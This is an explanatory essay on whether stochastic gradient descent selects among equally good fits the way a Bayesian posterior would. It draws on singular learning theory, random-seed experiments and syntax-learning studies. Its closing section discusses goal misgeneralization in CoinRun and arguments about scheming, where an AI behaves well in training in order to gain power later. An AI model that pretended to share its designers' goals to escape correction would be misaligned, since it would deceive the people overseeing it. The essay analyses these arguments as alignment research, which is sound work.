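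V(x₁, x₂) = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂)

The loss is zero along both axes, as in Levine's cross. When k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the loss is x₁⁴x₂². The horizontal axis (x₂ = 0) then has λ = 1/2, while the vertical axis (x₁ = 0) has λ = 1/4 and is more degenerate.

Suppose the parameters start on the horizontal axis. The valley around it gets wider towards the origin, because its curvature is proportional to x₁⁴, so the noise makes the parameters drift that way. Larsson calculates that, in the limit of a small learning rate, the pull towards the origin has strength

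(k₁/k₂) / |x₁|

With these exponents, the pull is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The parameters therefore reach the vertical axis, then wander along it and can't leave. If k₁ equals k₂, neither axis is more degenerate, and the parameters move to the crossing point and stop there.

He extends this picture to any analytic loss. The zero-loss parameters divide into layers according to λ and m, and the calculation suggests that the motion passes through increasingly degenerate layers and ends in the most degenerate one it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. The calculation does not cover two solutions in separate valleys, because no path within the zero-loss set connects them.

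The result lacks a proof that the motion converges, and it requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It also concerns the loss on one fixed training sample as the learning rate falls, whereas Watanabe's theorem concerns the expected loss as the sample grows. A network that memorises its training set has zero loss on that sample, so a pull towards degenerate parameters of the training loss need not lead to the solutions on which the posterior concentrates under Watanabe's theorem.

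Larsson nevertheless sees growing empirical evidence, including Chen and colleagues' study, that SGD is biased toward degenerate solutions. His own result offers a possible mechanism for part of this bias.

### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, but Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a huge range of maps, including maps that would produce bad learners. A low λ means that a function takes up a large volume of parameter space, and the theorems don't imply that such functions are simple.

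Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is θ₁, the coefficient of x is θ₂θ₃, the coefficient of x² is a product of three other parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ is more degenerate here than simpler polynomials that also fit, so a Bayesian learner would prefer it.

The example doesn't quite work under the volume definition of λ. With that one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and changing θ₁ changes the sum at the same rate everywhere. Every exact fit therefore has λ = 1/2. But the general point doesn't depend on this example. In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the more complicated function has the lower λ.

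Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied there that λ already depends on the prior, the map and the true distribution, so the theory doesn't ignore them. That is correct, but someone still has to calculate λ for neural networks and show that it is low for the functions we want them to learn. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism exactly.

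Skalse also objects that the theory relies on unlimited data, while classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise when data are plentiful. This is a strong point about average error. But the classical guarantees cover only inputs like those in training, and both the digit reader and the perfect photograph reader satisfy them. The guarantees don't determine which of the two a posterior favours, so the growing odds between equally good fits are not a weaker version of a classical result.

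Skalse, the critic, who co-wrote Mingard and colleagues' study, considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling for the difference not to matter much. Murfet thinks the gap is larger. A supporter of the theory, commenting on the April 2026 blog post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, conceded that it does not explain why SGD on very large networks generalises. The commenter expects posterior probabilities of regions to govern SGD's behaviour to a significant degree, but says this has yet to be shown.

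### Opposing staircases

Levine says a central open question is whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. A problem in the survey, Opposing staircases, is to settle this question in a first case where mathematicians can calculate both the geometry's prediction and the solutions gradient descent selects.

The case is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row with no non-linearity between them. The target also consists of a matrix, which one can split into independent components of different strengths. If a network with two such layers starts from small, suitably aligned weights, its estimate a of a component with strength s follows

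τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The estimate grows slowly while a is small, then quickly, and levels off at s. Stronger components take off earlier. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and well-separated take-off times, the loss starts near 7 and falls in steps to 2.5, 0.5 and 0. This is the descending staircase.

Each step before the last is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that λ should rise as the loss falls, since each new component takes more parameters to specify. The problem is to prove or refute this.

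λ has no standard definition at a saddle, which is part of the difficulty. It measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks, but near a saddle there are always parameters with a lower loss. Levine suggests taking the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent at which their volume shrinks as ε does.

In the smallest possible network, this candidate falls when it should rise. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, and the target is to multiply it by 1, so that the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about ab, and the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The candidate therefore falls at the only step, from the saddle to the solutions. A different definition might still give a quantity that rises, so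 choosing the right one is a substantial part of the problem.

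## What decides between functions that fit equally well

If two functions with positive prior probability both fit the training set exactly, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, whatever the order of the examples, the learning rate or the optimiser. Replacing the training set with another that both functions fit exactly doesn't change the odds either. SGD has no such guarantee, so experimenters can vary the example order, learning rate, optimiser or training set and check whether the functions it finds change too.

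Comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling requires many runs. If a posterior favors one function over another by three to one, a quarter of its draws still give the less likely function, so two runs can end at different functions even if SGD samples from the posterior. The test is whether the share of runs ending at each function changes with something that does not affect the posterior. A persistent prior is enough to explain any result that a posterior could produce, but if no fixed prior could lead to the result, SGD must be selecting between fits by a different rule.

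The guarantee covers complete functions, whereas experimenters usually report rules, such as reading the digit. Many functions follow the same rule on the disputed inputs and differ elsewhere. New data can eliminate most of the functions that follow one rule and few of those that follow the other. The posterior odds between the rules then change, even if the data never contradict either. (When outputs vary continuously, more data can also raise the odds of the more degenerate of two regions.)

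### Pixels that are always blank

Exact posterior samples are out of reach for large networks, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came close for a 20-layer image network in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the parameters like a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The method gives the particle a random push and follows its path for thousands of small steps to reach a candidate sample. A final check accepts or rejects that candidate.

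Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step needed the gradient on all 40,960 training photographs. The run used as much computing as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Three separate runs agreed closely on the spread of about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed.

On ordinary test photographs, the average prediction of these samples was more accurate than the prediction of a single SGD network or the average prediction of 50. On heavily corrupted photographs, a single SGD network did better than the averaged samples.

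Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this reversal to directions in which the training images never vary. The simplest case is a corner pixel that is blank, with value zero, in every training image of a digit. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight w on a blank pixel has no effect on any training output. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, then

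P(w, other weights | S) = P(w) × P(other weights | S)

The posterior for w is the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains. In SGD with weight decay, the loss doesn't change w either, but the decay shrinks it towards zero.

Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches 100 pixels that were blank in training. If the weights on those pixels still have their prior standard deviation of 0.1, the noise typically shifts the unit's input by √100 × 3 × 0.1 = 3. If weight decay has reduced the weights to 0.001, the shift is only 0.03.

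The table compares the average prediction of the posterior samples with a single network trained by SGD with weight decay.

| Test images | Posterior average | SGD with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Digits with random noise | 43.2% | 70.6% |
| Brightened digits | 22.3% | 50.6% |
| Digits with stripes | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 44% | 69% |

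On clean photographs, the posterior average was more than five points ahead. The stripes show that corruption doesn't always favour SGD. Which method it favours depends on whether it moves images in directions that the training set never covered.

Izmailov and colleagues also changed the prior so that the first-layer weights had little spread in directions where the training images hardly vary. For another digit network, this raised the posterior's accuracy on noisy images from 32.7% to 58.3%. Under either prior, the training data provided almost no information about the weights in those directions, so the posterior there stayed close to the prior.

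SGD without weight decay is similar, because the weights on blank pixels keep their starting values, so the starting distribution acts as the prior. In networks trained this way, smaller starting weights gave higher accuracy on most kinds of corruption. The starting distribution is often narrower than the priors in these experiments. For example, Kaiming initialisation would give the weights on a digit's 784 pixels a standard deviation of about 0.05, half the prior's 0.1. Some of SGD's advantage can therefore come from a narrower prior. Weight decay selects differently, since it removes the spread that a posterior would keep.

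In an experiment similar to the one with stacked digits and photographs, Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that perfectly indicated the label to each training digit, then tested the networks on digits without those pixels. With one architecture, a single SGD network classified 48.6% correctly, an average of ten SGD networks 73.0%, and the posterior average 64.3%. The average of ten is the fairer comparison, since averaging alone can improve accuracy. With a simpler architecture, the posterior did better, 90.8% to 88.7%. So SGD relied on the added pixels less than the posterior in the first case and more in the second. The difference suggests that SGD selects functions by a different rule than the posterior, although weight decay and the small number of SGD networks may account for some of it.

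### Copying odd numbers

In Skalse's example, a network learns to copy odd binary numbers. The last input digit is always 1, so copying that digit and always writing 1 fit the training data equally well.

Suppose a single layer computes the last output digit as w times the last input digit plus a bias b, and writes 1 if the result is above 0.5. The training numbers are all odd, so their last digit is always 1, and the layer fits them whenever w + b = 1. Training removes any influence of the other input digits, because they vary while the correct answer stays the same. For an even number the layer's output is b alone, so it copies the final 0 correctly unless b is above 0.5.

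This is the two-feature linear model again, with the bias as the second feature, so gradient descent preserves the difference between w and b. If both start from distributions centred on zero, the difference is positive in half the runs, and the model copies the 0. In the other half, the difference is negative, and the model writes 1. With equal prior variances, the posterior gives the same even split.

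Engineers often start biases at or near zero, so suppose the starting variance is 1 for w and 0.01 for b. Gradient descent still copies the 0 in only half the runs. Under the posterior, w now makes up nearly all of the sum and b is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so almost every posterior draw copies correctly. If gradient descent includes slight weight decay, w and b both end near 0.5, which puts the output for an even number at the threshold.

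Training on more odd numbers would not change any of these results, and neither would learning to copy the other digits, because they have separate weights. Unreliable copying of even numbers is therefore consistent with both explanations. A posterior can fail in this way, but its failure rate can differ from that of gradient descent.

### Changing only the optimiser

The odd-number example also shows that learning rates can affect which of the equally good fits training finds. If w has 100 times the learning rate of b, matching the ratio of their starting variances, gradient descent becomes an exact posterior sampler and almost every run copies the final 0. With equal learning rates, only half of the runs copy it. The data and the starting distribution are the same in both cases, so no fixed prior can explain the change.

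The function a trained network computes also depends on the optimiser. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on some kinds of corrupted digits, SGD was more accurate than Adam and Adadelta with a fully connected network, but less accurate than both with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. SGD and Adam also favoured different features in the experiment with coloured patches. A posterior for a given architecture does not depend on the optimiser, so both results suggest that training selects functions by a different rule.

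These experiments don't show how large the effect is for functions that fit exactly equally well, because two optimisers can also stop with slightly different training losses. Mingard and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing only networks that classified every training example correctly, and the optimiser still affected how often training produced each function.

### Random seeds

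In one of the best-known experiments on random seeds, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The two sentences have the same words but neither implies the other, so a model that relies on shared words gets the pair wrong. The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

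According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lay in separate low-loss regions of parameter space. If SGD seldom crosses between these regions, the share of runs that end in each one need not match that region's posterior probability.

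D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition when they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pairs of networks gave different predictions for 16% of ordinary test images and for 51% of images from a collection with unusual settings and viewpoints.

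A larger model trained on more data still varied from run to run. Across 30 runs from the same pre-trained network, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

The same pattern has appeared in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a speech-recognition system built on a language model and trained on 460 hours of speech. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on the other collection.

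All six runs started from the same weights. The seed affected only the data order and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Random starting weights, which produce the posterior draws in linear models, therefore can't explain the speech results. Noise during training could still produce posterior draws, but only if it behaved like the noise in Langevin dynamics.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports less variation in language models with three billion parameters. Across three seeds, their average score on a range of tasks varied by only 0.5 points. Training some models first on artificial strings of brackets raised that average by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so one seed alone could have suggested either a benefit or a harm.

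*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) reports 50 training runs of language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. The tests measured general performance and the models' internal representations, but they weren't designed to distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well.

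Models with similar average performance can also disagree on individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the lowest possible overlap, because two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20% of the examples.

Predictions on ordinary text sometimes converge across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word predictions of models with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Predictions also converged faster for common words than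 for rare ones.

Larger models converge much as Blackwell and Dubins proved that the opinions of Bayesian learners merge. Their theorem is about the long run, so a temporary divergence doesn't contradict it. But this resemblance doesn't show that training is Bayesian, since many ways of fitting a large dataset would lead to similar predictions on common words.

Wide variation between seeds fits both explanations, because a posterior divided between two rules would also produce different rules in different draws. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the share of runs that follow each rule with that rule's posterior probability, which none of these experiments measured.

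### Turning statements into questions

In experiments with artificial grammars, the competing rules are explicit. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first such verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the one that belongs to the main clause.

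Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question by moving "does". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule moves "doesn't" and gives an ungrammatical question. The training set contained only questions for which the two rules give the same result.

The networks also learned to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied which statements they copied. Some contained a clause that interrupts the main one, such as "who doesn't sing". When the training set included no interrupted statements, none of the 50 networks, each trained from a different random seed, learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were interrupted, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly.

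This shift can be consistent with Bayesian updating, even though the copied statements don't contradict either rule for forming questions. A posterior could shift in the same way if networks that copy interrupted statements correctly also tend to form questions hierarchically. The table shows an invented prior restricted to functions that fit the training questions, and how it changes when the network must also copy interrupted statements.

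| Rule for questions | Copies interrupted statements correctly | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 90% | 0% |
| Linear | Yes | 1% | 11% |
| Hierarchical | No | 1% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | Yes | 8% | 89% |

The linear rule's share falls from 91% to 11% when the new data are added. But among functions that fit all the data, old and new, the odds favour the hierarchical rule eight to one both before and after the addition. The new data eliminated most of the linear-rule functions because they failed at copying, not because of how they formed questions.

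This differs from copying odd numbers, where learning one digit has no effect on another. The effect of data about one task on the choice of rule in another depends on how the prior connects the two tasks. Nobody has measured that connection for these Transformers, so the shift is consistent with either a persistent prior or a different selection rule.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave less predictable results. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures and tested each network every 2,000 steps on questions where the rules disagree. They measured instability as the average size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next:

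TV = (1/T) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

where T is the number of tests and Acc_t the accuracy at test t. A network whose accuracy alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6. Runs that settled down ended near either 0% or 100%, meaning that they followed one of the rules consistently. When a tenth of the copied statements were uninterrupted, some stable runs ended at each extreme. Other runs kept oscillating, although their accuracy on ordinary questions remained perfect.

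A posterior split between two rules would produce runs at both extremes, and a sampler moving between them would oscillate. But if training were such a sampler, the time spent on each rule would match the posterior odds, whatever the learning rate. The learning rate in these experiments fell steadily towards zero, so the final rule may depend partly on which rule a network was following when its steps became too small to change that rule, though the experiments don't test this.

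The variety of sentence structures also affected which rule the networks learned. With fewer than five structures in the interrupted statements, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures but couldn't extend it to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, it reliably produced the hierarchical rule. A posterior could also move from memorised structures to a general rule as structures are added, because each new one eliminates functions that handle only the earlier ones.

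### Predicting the whole sentence

The training objective can also change which rule a network learns. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, including forming questions. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word from the words before it, consistently led to hierarchical rules. Several of the other objectives measured error only on the answer.

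A posterior can depend on the objective, because the objective determines the likelihood. In one example from Ahuja and colleagues, the statement, an instruction to form a question, and the question total 21 words and symbols. Language modelling scores all 21, while the objectives that count only the answer score the last ten. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions for every training question but have different likelihoods under language modelling, and so not fit equally well, because one predicts the statements better.

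Ahuja and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation of what the networks learned. For a simpler task, choosing between verb forms such as "swims" and "swim", they wrote hierarchical grammars and grammars that follow the linear rule. They gave each grammar a prior probability that favours simplicity and a likelihood based on how well it predicts the training sentences. When a hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior, the Transformers generalised hierarchically. In another case, a linear grammar had the higher posterior, and the Transformers didn't learn the hierarchical rule.

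The second case makes the explanation more convincing, since a theory that always predicted hierarchical rules would have got it wrong. But the prior is over grammars that researchers wrote by hand and is not the Transformers' function prior. The match shows that the networks can learn rules similar to those a Bayesian learner with a preference for simple grammars would choose, but it doesn't show how often SGD would find each rule.

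The grammars may also differ in how well they predict the training sentences, so the choice between them may not depend on the prior alone. If one grammar gave each of 50,000 sentences a probability 1% higher than the other did, the likelihood ratio would be about 10²¹⁶ to one. That would outweigh almost any prior preference between the grammars, even if the sentences never contained a case on which their verb rules disagree.

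Ahuja and colleagues removed parts of the trained networks and found smaller networks inside them, some following the linear rule and others the hierarchical rule. Both kinds persisted throughout training, even when the whole network mostly followed one rule. After they added examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the smaller networks that followed the linear rule disappeared. Which rule a network follows may therefore depend on the balance between the smaller networks inside it, which could help explain the oscillations that Qin and colleagues observed.

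### The order of the examples

For two batches of data A and B, the posterior is

P(f | A, B) ∝ P(A | f) × P(B | f) × P(f)

Reversing the batches only reverses the order of multiplication, provided the learner treats the examples as independent once the function is known. A Bayesian learner who expected the correct function to change over time could reasonably give recent examples more weight, but the posterior P_B does not.

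The function that gradient descent learns can depend strongly on the order of the batches if it trains on one and then moves on to another. Suppose a linear model has weights (0, 0), batch A is the input (1, 1) with label 1, and batch B is the input (1, 0) with label 0. Training on A until it fits gives weights (0.5, 0.5). Training on B until it fits then changes only the first weight and gives (0, 0.5), so the prediction for A falls from 1 to 0.5. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

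In the reverse order, the model already fits B at the start, and training on A moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where it gets B wrong. A Bayesian learner with noise-free labels would reach (0, 1) in either order. Gradient descent also approaches (0, 1) if it keeps alternating between the batches, so in this example it forgets, and departs from the posterior, because it doesn't return to earlier data.

It is also a failure to fit all the data, so it isn't direct evidence that order affects the choice between equally good fits. In a linear model, order has no effect on that choice, because gradient descent ends at the fit closest to its starting point. A network with several separate low-loss regions can behave differently, because early examples may lead it into one region and later examples that all the regions fit won't push it into another. The speech experiment is consistent with this, although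 dropout could also have caused the variation between its seeds.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) found evidence that the order of training data leaves a lasting trace. It fine-tuned language models in six successive stages on different material, with five passes over the data in each stage, then measured their internal activity on test prompts about material from each stage. In all four runs shown, the averages for the six stages lay almost on a straight line, in training order. The models could also use this information about order directly.

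If the material in the six stages was otherwise alike, a posterior that ignores order would not favor this arrangement, so the result fits a different selection rule. The trace of training order need not affect every choice between equally good fits, since a network's internal activity can differ without changing its answers. A run's random choices can also leave lasting traces. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes earlier work in which trained language models kept an identifiable trace of their random seed.

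Random shuffling limits some of these effects. P_SGD is an average over random batch orders, so the effect of any one order shows up only as variation between runs, and a posterior also varies between draws. When training has fixed stages, every run sees the data in the same sequence, so the effect doesn't average out. To measure it, one could train many networks on A then B and many others on B then A, keeping only those that fit both batches at the end. If the two groups followed the competing rules in different proportions, no posterior that ignores order could match both groups.

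## What this means for arguments about learned goals

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers can check how a system behaves in training, but several goals may lead to the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. People often try to predict which goal a system will learn by arguing that training favours certain goals, such as simpler ones. Both these arguments and the objections to them borrow from Bayesian statistics.

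### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other hazards, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right end.

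When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins by accident.

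Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

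One would expect this if the original problem was a failure of identifiability. When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin earns the same rewards as one that seeks the end. Moving the coin in 2% of levels makes the two goals distinguishable.

Agents can fail to learn a goal even when their training data distinguish it from a substitute. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a substitute. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, so the substitute was going to that corner. With standard training, agents kept following the substitute until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

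Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this without a prior. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels separates the goals, an agent that follows the substitute perfectly loses at most α in average reward. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible average, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. Their theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but doesn't give its probability.

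For an ideal Bayesian learner, the number of separating examples matters, not their share, so more levels can make up for a smaller share. But in the game with the lowest threshold, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that substantially longer training, which kept supplying new levels, made agents only slightly more robust. This suggests that the share matters in its own right, although the comparison is loose because a reward is not a likelihood. The classical concentration theorems also require data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An agent's data meet neither condition, because its actions affect what it sees next.

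Even the list of candidate goals can be misleading. The agents in CoinRun had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The estimated reward was highest just before the wall. The action component had learned to move right, while the reward estimator had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, although both had trained on the same levels.

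### Can enough data swamp the bias?

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that growing datasets won't make the biases of training negligible, and his main evidence is double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can barely fit the training set. In still larger networks the error falls again, although they can't fit the training data any better.

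Hubinger concludes that the later improvement must come from which of the possible fits training selects. He attributes this selection to an implicit prior created jointly by the architecture and SGD. He compares training to a learner that keeps enlarging its set of hypotheses and always picks the one with the highest posterior probability. At first the learner finds hypotheses that fit better. Once the fit is perfect, it can improve only by finding hypotheses with a higher prior.

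A commenter replied that this doesn't contradict the original argument. The bias should matter less as the dataset grows if the network stays the same size, and more as the network grows if the dataset stays the same, because one function then has to be picked out of a larger set using the same information. Double descent is consistent with both claims. When both the network and the dataset grow, the outcome depends on which grows faster.

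People who expect data to overwhelm the bias assume that SGD weighs evidence roughly as Bayes' rule does, while Hubinger assumes that, among perfect fits, SGD finds something like the most probable hypothesis under an implicit prior. His assumption is stronger than assuming that SGD samples from the posterior, since sampling would sometimes produce less probable hypotheses. Another commenter asked whether double descent also occurs when one averages predictions over a posterior, or only when one optimises a single network. If it occurs only with optimisation, it is poor evidence about Bayesian learners.

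Hubinger's argument is also limited to networks with zero training error, which a language model can't reach because it can't predict every next word with certainty. One commenter added that engineers usually stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, and that double descent then disappears.

However large the dataset is relative to the network, though, it can override a preference between two learned goals only if some of the examples distinguish them. Double descent concerns errors on new data of the same kind as the training data. Someone could train a CoinRun agent of fixed size on ever more levels with the coin at the end, as the reply requires, and the data would still contain no evidence about whether to seek the coin or the end of the level.

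### Counting goals and counting programs

Much of the debate concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting this. According to the argument, many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

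In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems, and almost all of them are useless on other problems. Yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any.

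The example refutes a count that gives every function equal weight, but it doesn't refute a Bayesian account of SGD, because the prior over functions strongly favours some simple ones. A posterior based on that prior can generalise well even if most functions that fit the training data generalise badly.

In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger proposed counting programs instead. Suppose a computer reads an endless string of random bits as its program. The string begins with a given n-bit rule with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever bits follow. A short general rule is therefore more likely than a long program that memorises the training data, so this way of counting predicts that networks generalise.

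Hubinger argued that the same count could still favour scheming, assuming that the systems differ only in their goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify. It takes 15 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, which he considers enough for scheming, and another ten to select a particular long-term goal. Each long-term goal therefore takes 25 bits and is less probable than the intended one, but there are 1,024 of them, with a combined probability of 2⁻¹⁵. The intended goal has probability 2⁻²⁰, so the odds in favour of scheming are 32 to one.

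One of the essay's authors saw no reason why reasoning about random programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger called it a reasonable first approximation and agreed that the real biases of training are not purely about simplicity. The odds of 32 to one need much more than a first approximation, because they hold only if SGD selects goals with probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus their length in bits, and if the estimated lengths are right to within a few bits. If the difference in length were overestimated by five bits, the odds would be even.

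Carlsmith had a different objection to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. SGD's preference for functions that generalise doesn't show whether it favours schemers, because a schemer may also do well on new problems. Finding out would require knowing which bias makes networks generalise and whether that bias favours some goals over others. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, and that scheming would require an abrupt change in behaviour in response to subtle cues. Researchers could test this claim about real networks without assuming that SGD is Bayesian.

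### What fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith also examines the argument that schemers are more likely because their goals can be simpler. He distinguishes several meanings of "simple". It can mean that a network's algorithm would be short if rewritten in a programming language, or that the algorithm uses few of the network's parameters. Some people use the word for anything with a high prior probability, which makes it trivially true that simpler hypotheses are more likely.

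Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters. In a network with a trillion parameters, that is one part in 20 billion, and he thinks the advantage may well be very small.

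Whether it is small depends on why training favours simplicity. He considers one mechanism in which a simpler algorithm earns more reward because it frees parameters for other work. Freeing fifty parameters out of a trillion would hardly affect reward. But he also cites Mingard's work on SGD as a Bayesian sampler with a prior that favours simple functions. If every extra bit halved a goal's prior probability, a goal that took 50 more bits to specify would start out about 10¹⁵ times less probable. If both goals fitted the data perfectly, an exact posterior would preserve that ratio however long training continued.

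The same 50 bits are therefore negligible on one account of SGD and overwhelming on the other. The evidence from Mingard and colleagues doesn't justify the larger figure, because it comes from labels on small sets of test inputs. Nobody has measured how the length of a goal's description affects the prior probability of a network that pursues it.

Carlsmith mentions an odd consequence of the strongest form of the simplicity argument. If maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a schemer that wanted to maximise hydrogen, even if all its tasks were about gold coins. He doubts this, partly because he suspects that the path SGD takes matters.

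### Does the path matter?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) distinguishes high from low path dependence. Runs of the same training process can end at very different models under high path dependence, depending on what happens early on, while similar runs end at essentially the same simple solution under low path dependence. His evidence for high path dependence includes the copies of BERT that differed so much on sentences with shared words. For low path dependence, he cites Mingard and colleagues, along with "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic appears to make little progress for a long time and then learns the exact rule. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

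Knowing whether training runs agree with each other helps predict what training will do, but it doesn't show whether the training is Bayesian. Linear regression runs from random starting weights can disagree even though their results follow a posterior. In the small model with squared weights and label noise, the runs agree without following one.

Hubinger thinks scheming would be harder to correct than the kind of mistake seen in CoinRun. Designers can address that mistake by moving the coin during training, and he expects future training to include enough varied situations to rule out similar mistakes. But a system that wants what its designers want and one that only pretends to could behave identically in every training situation, so only the biases of training would determine which one it produced.

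The argument is valid for a perfect pretender. A real one might occasionally misjudge what its designers wanted, or put effort into planning when an honest system could devote that effort to the task. The pretender and the honest system would then differ slightly in training reward, and the data would favour one of them, though perhaps too weakly to matter. Hubinger's argument up to this point doesn't require SGD to be Bayesian. That premise is needed only when someone uses a prior to calculate how likely each system is.

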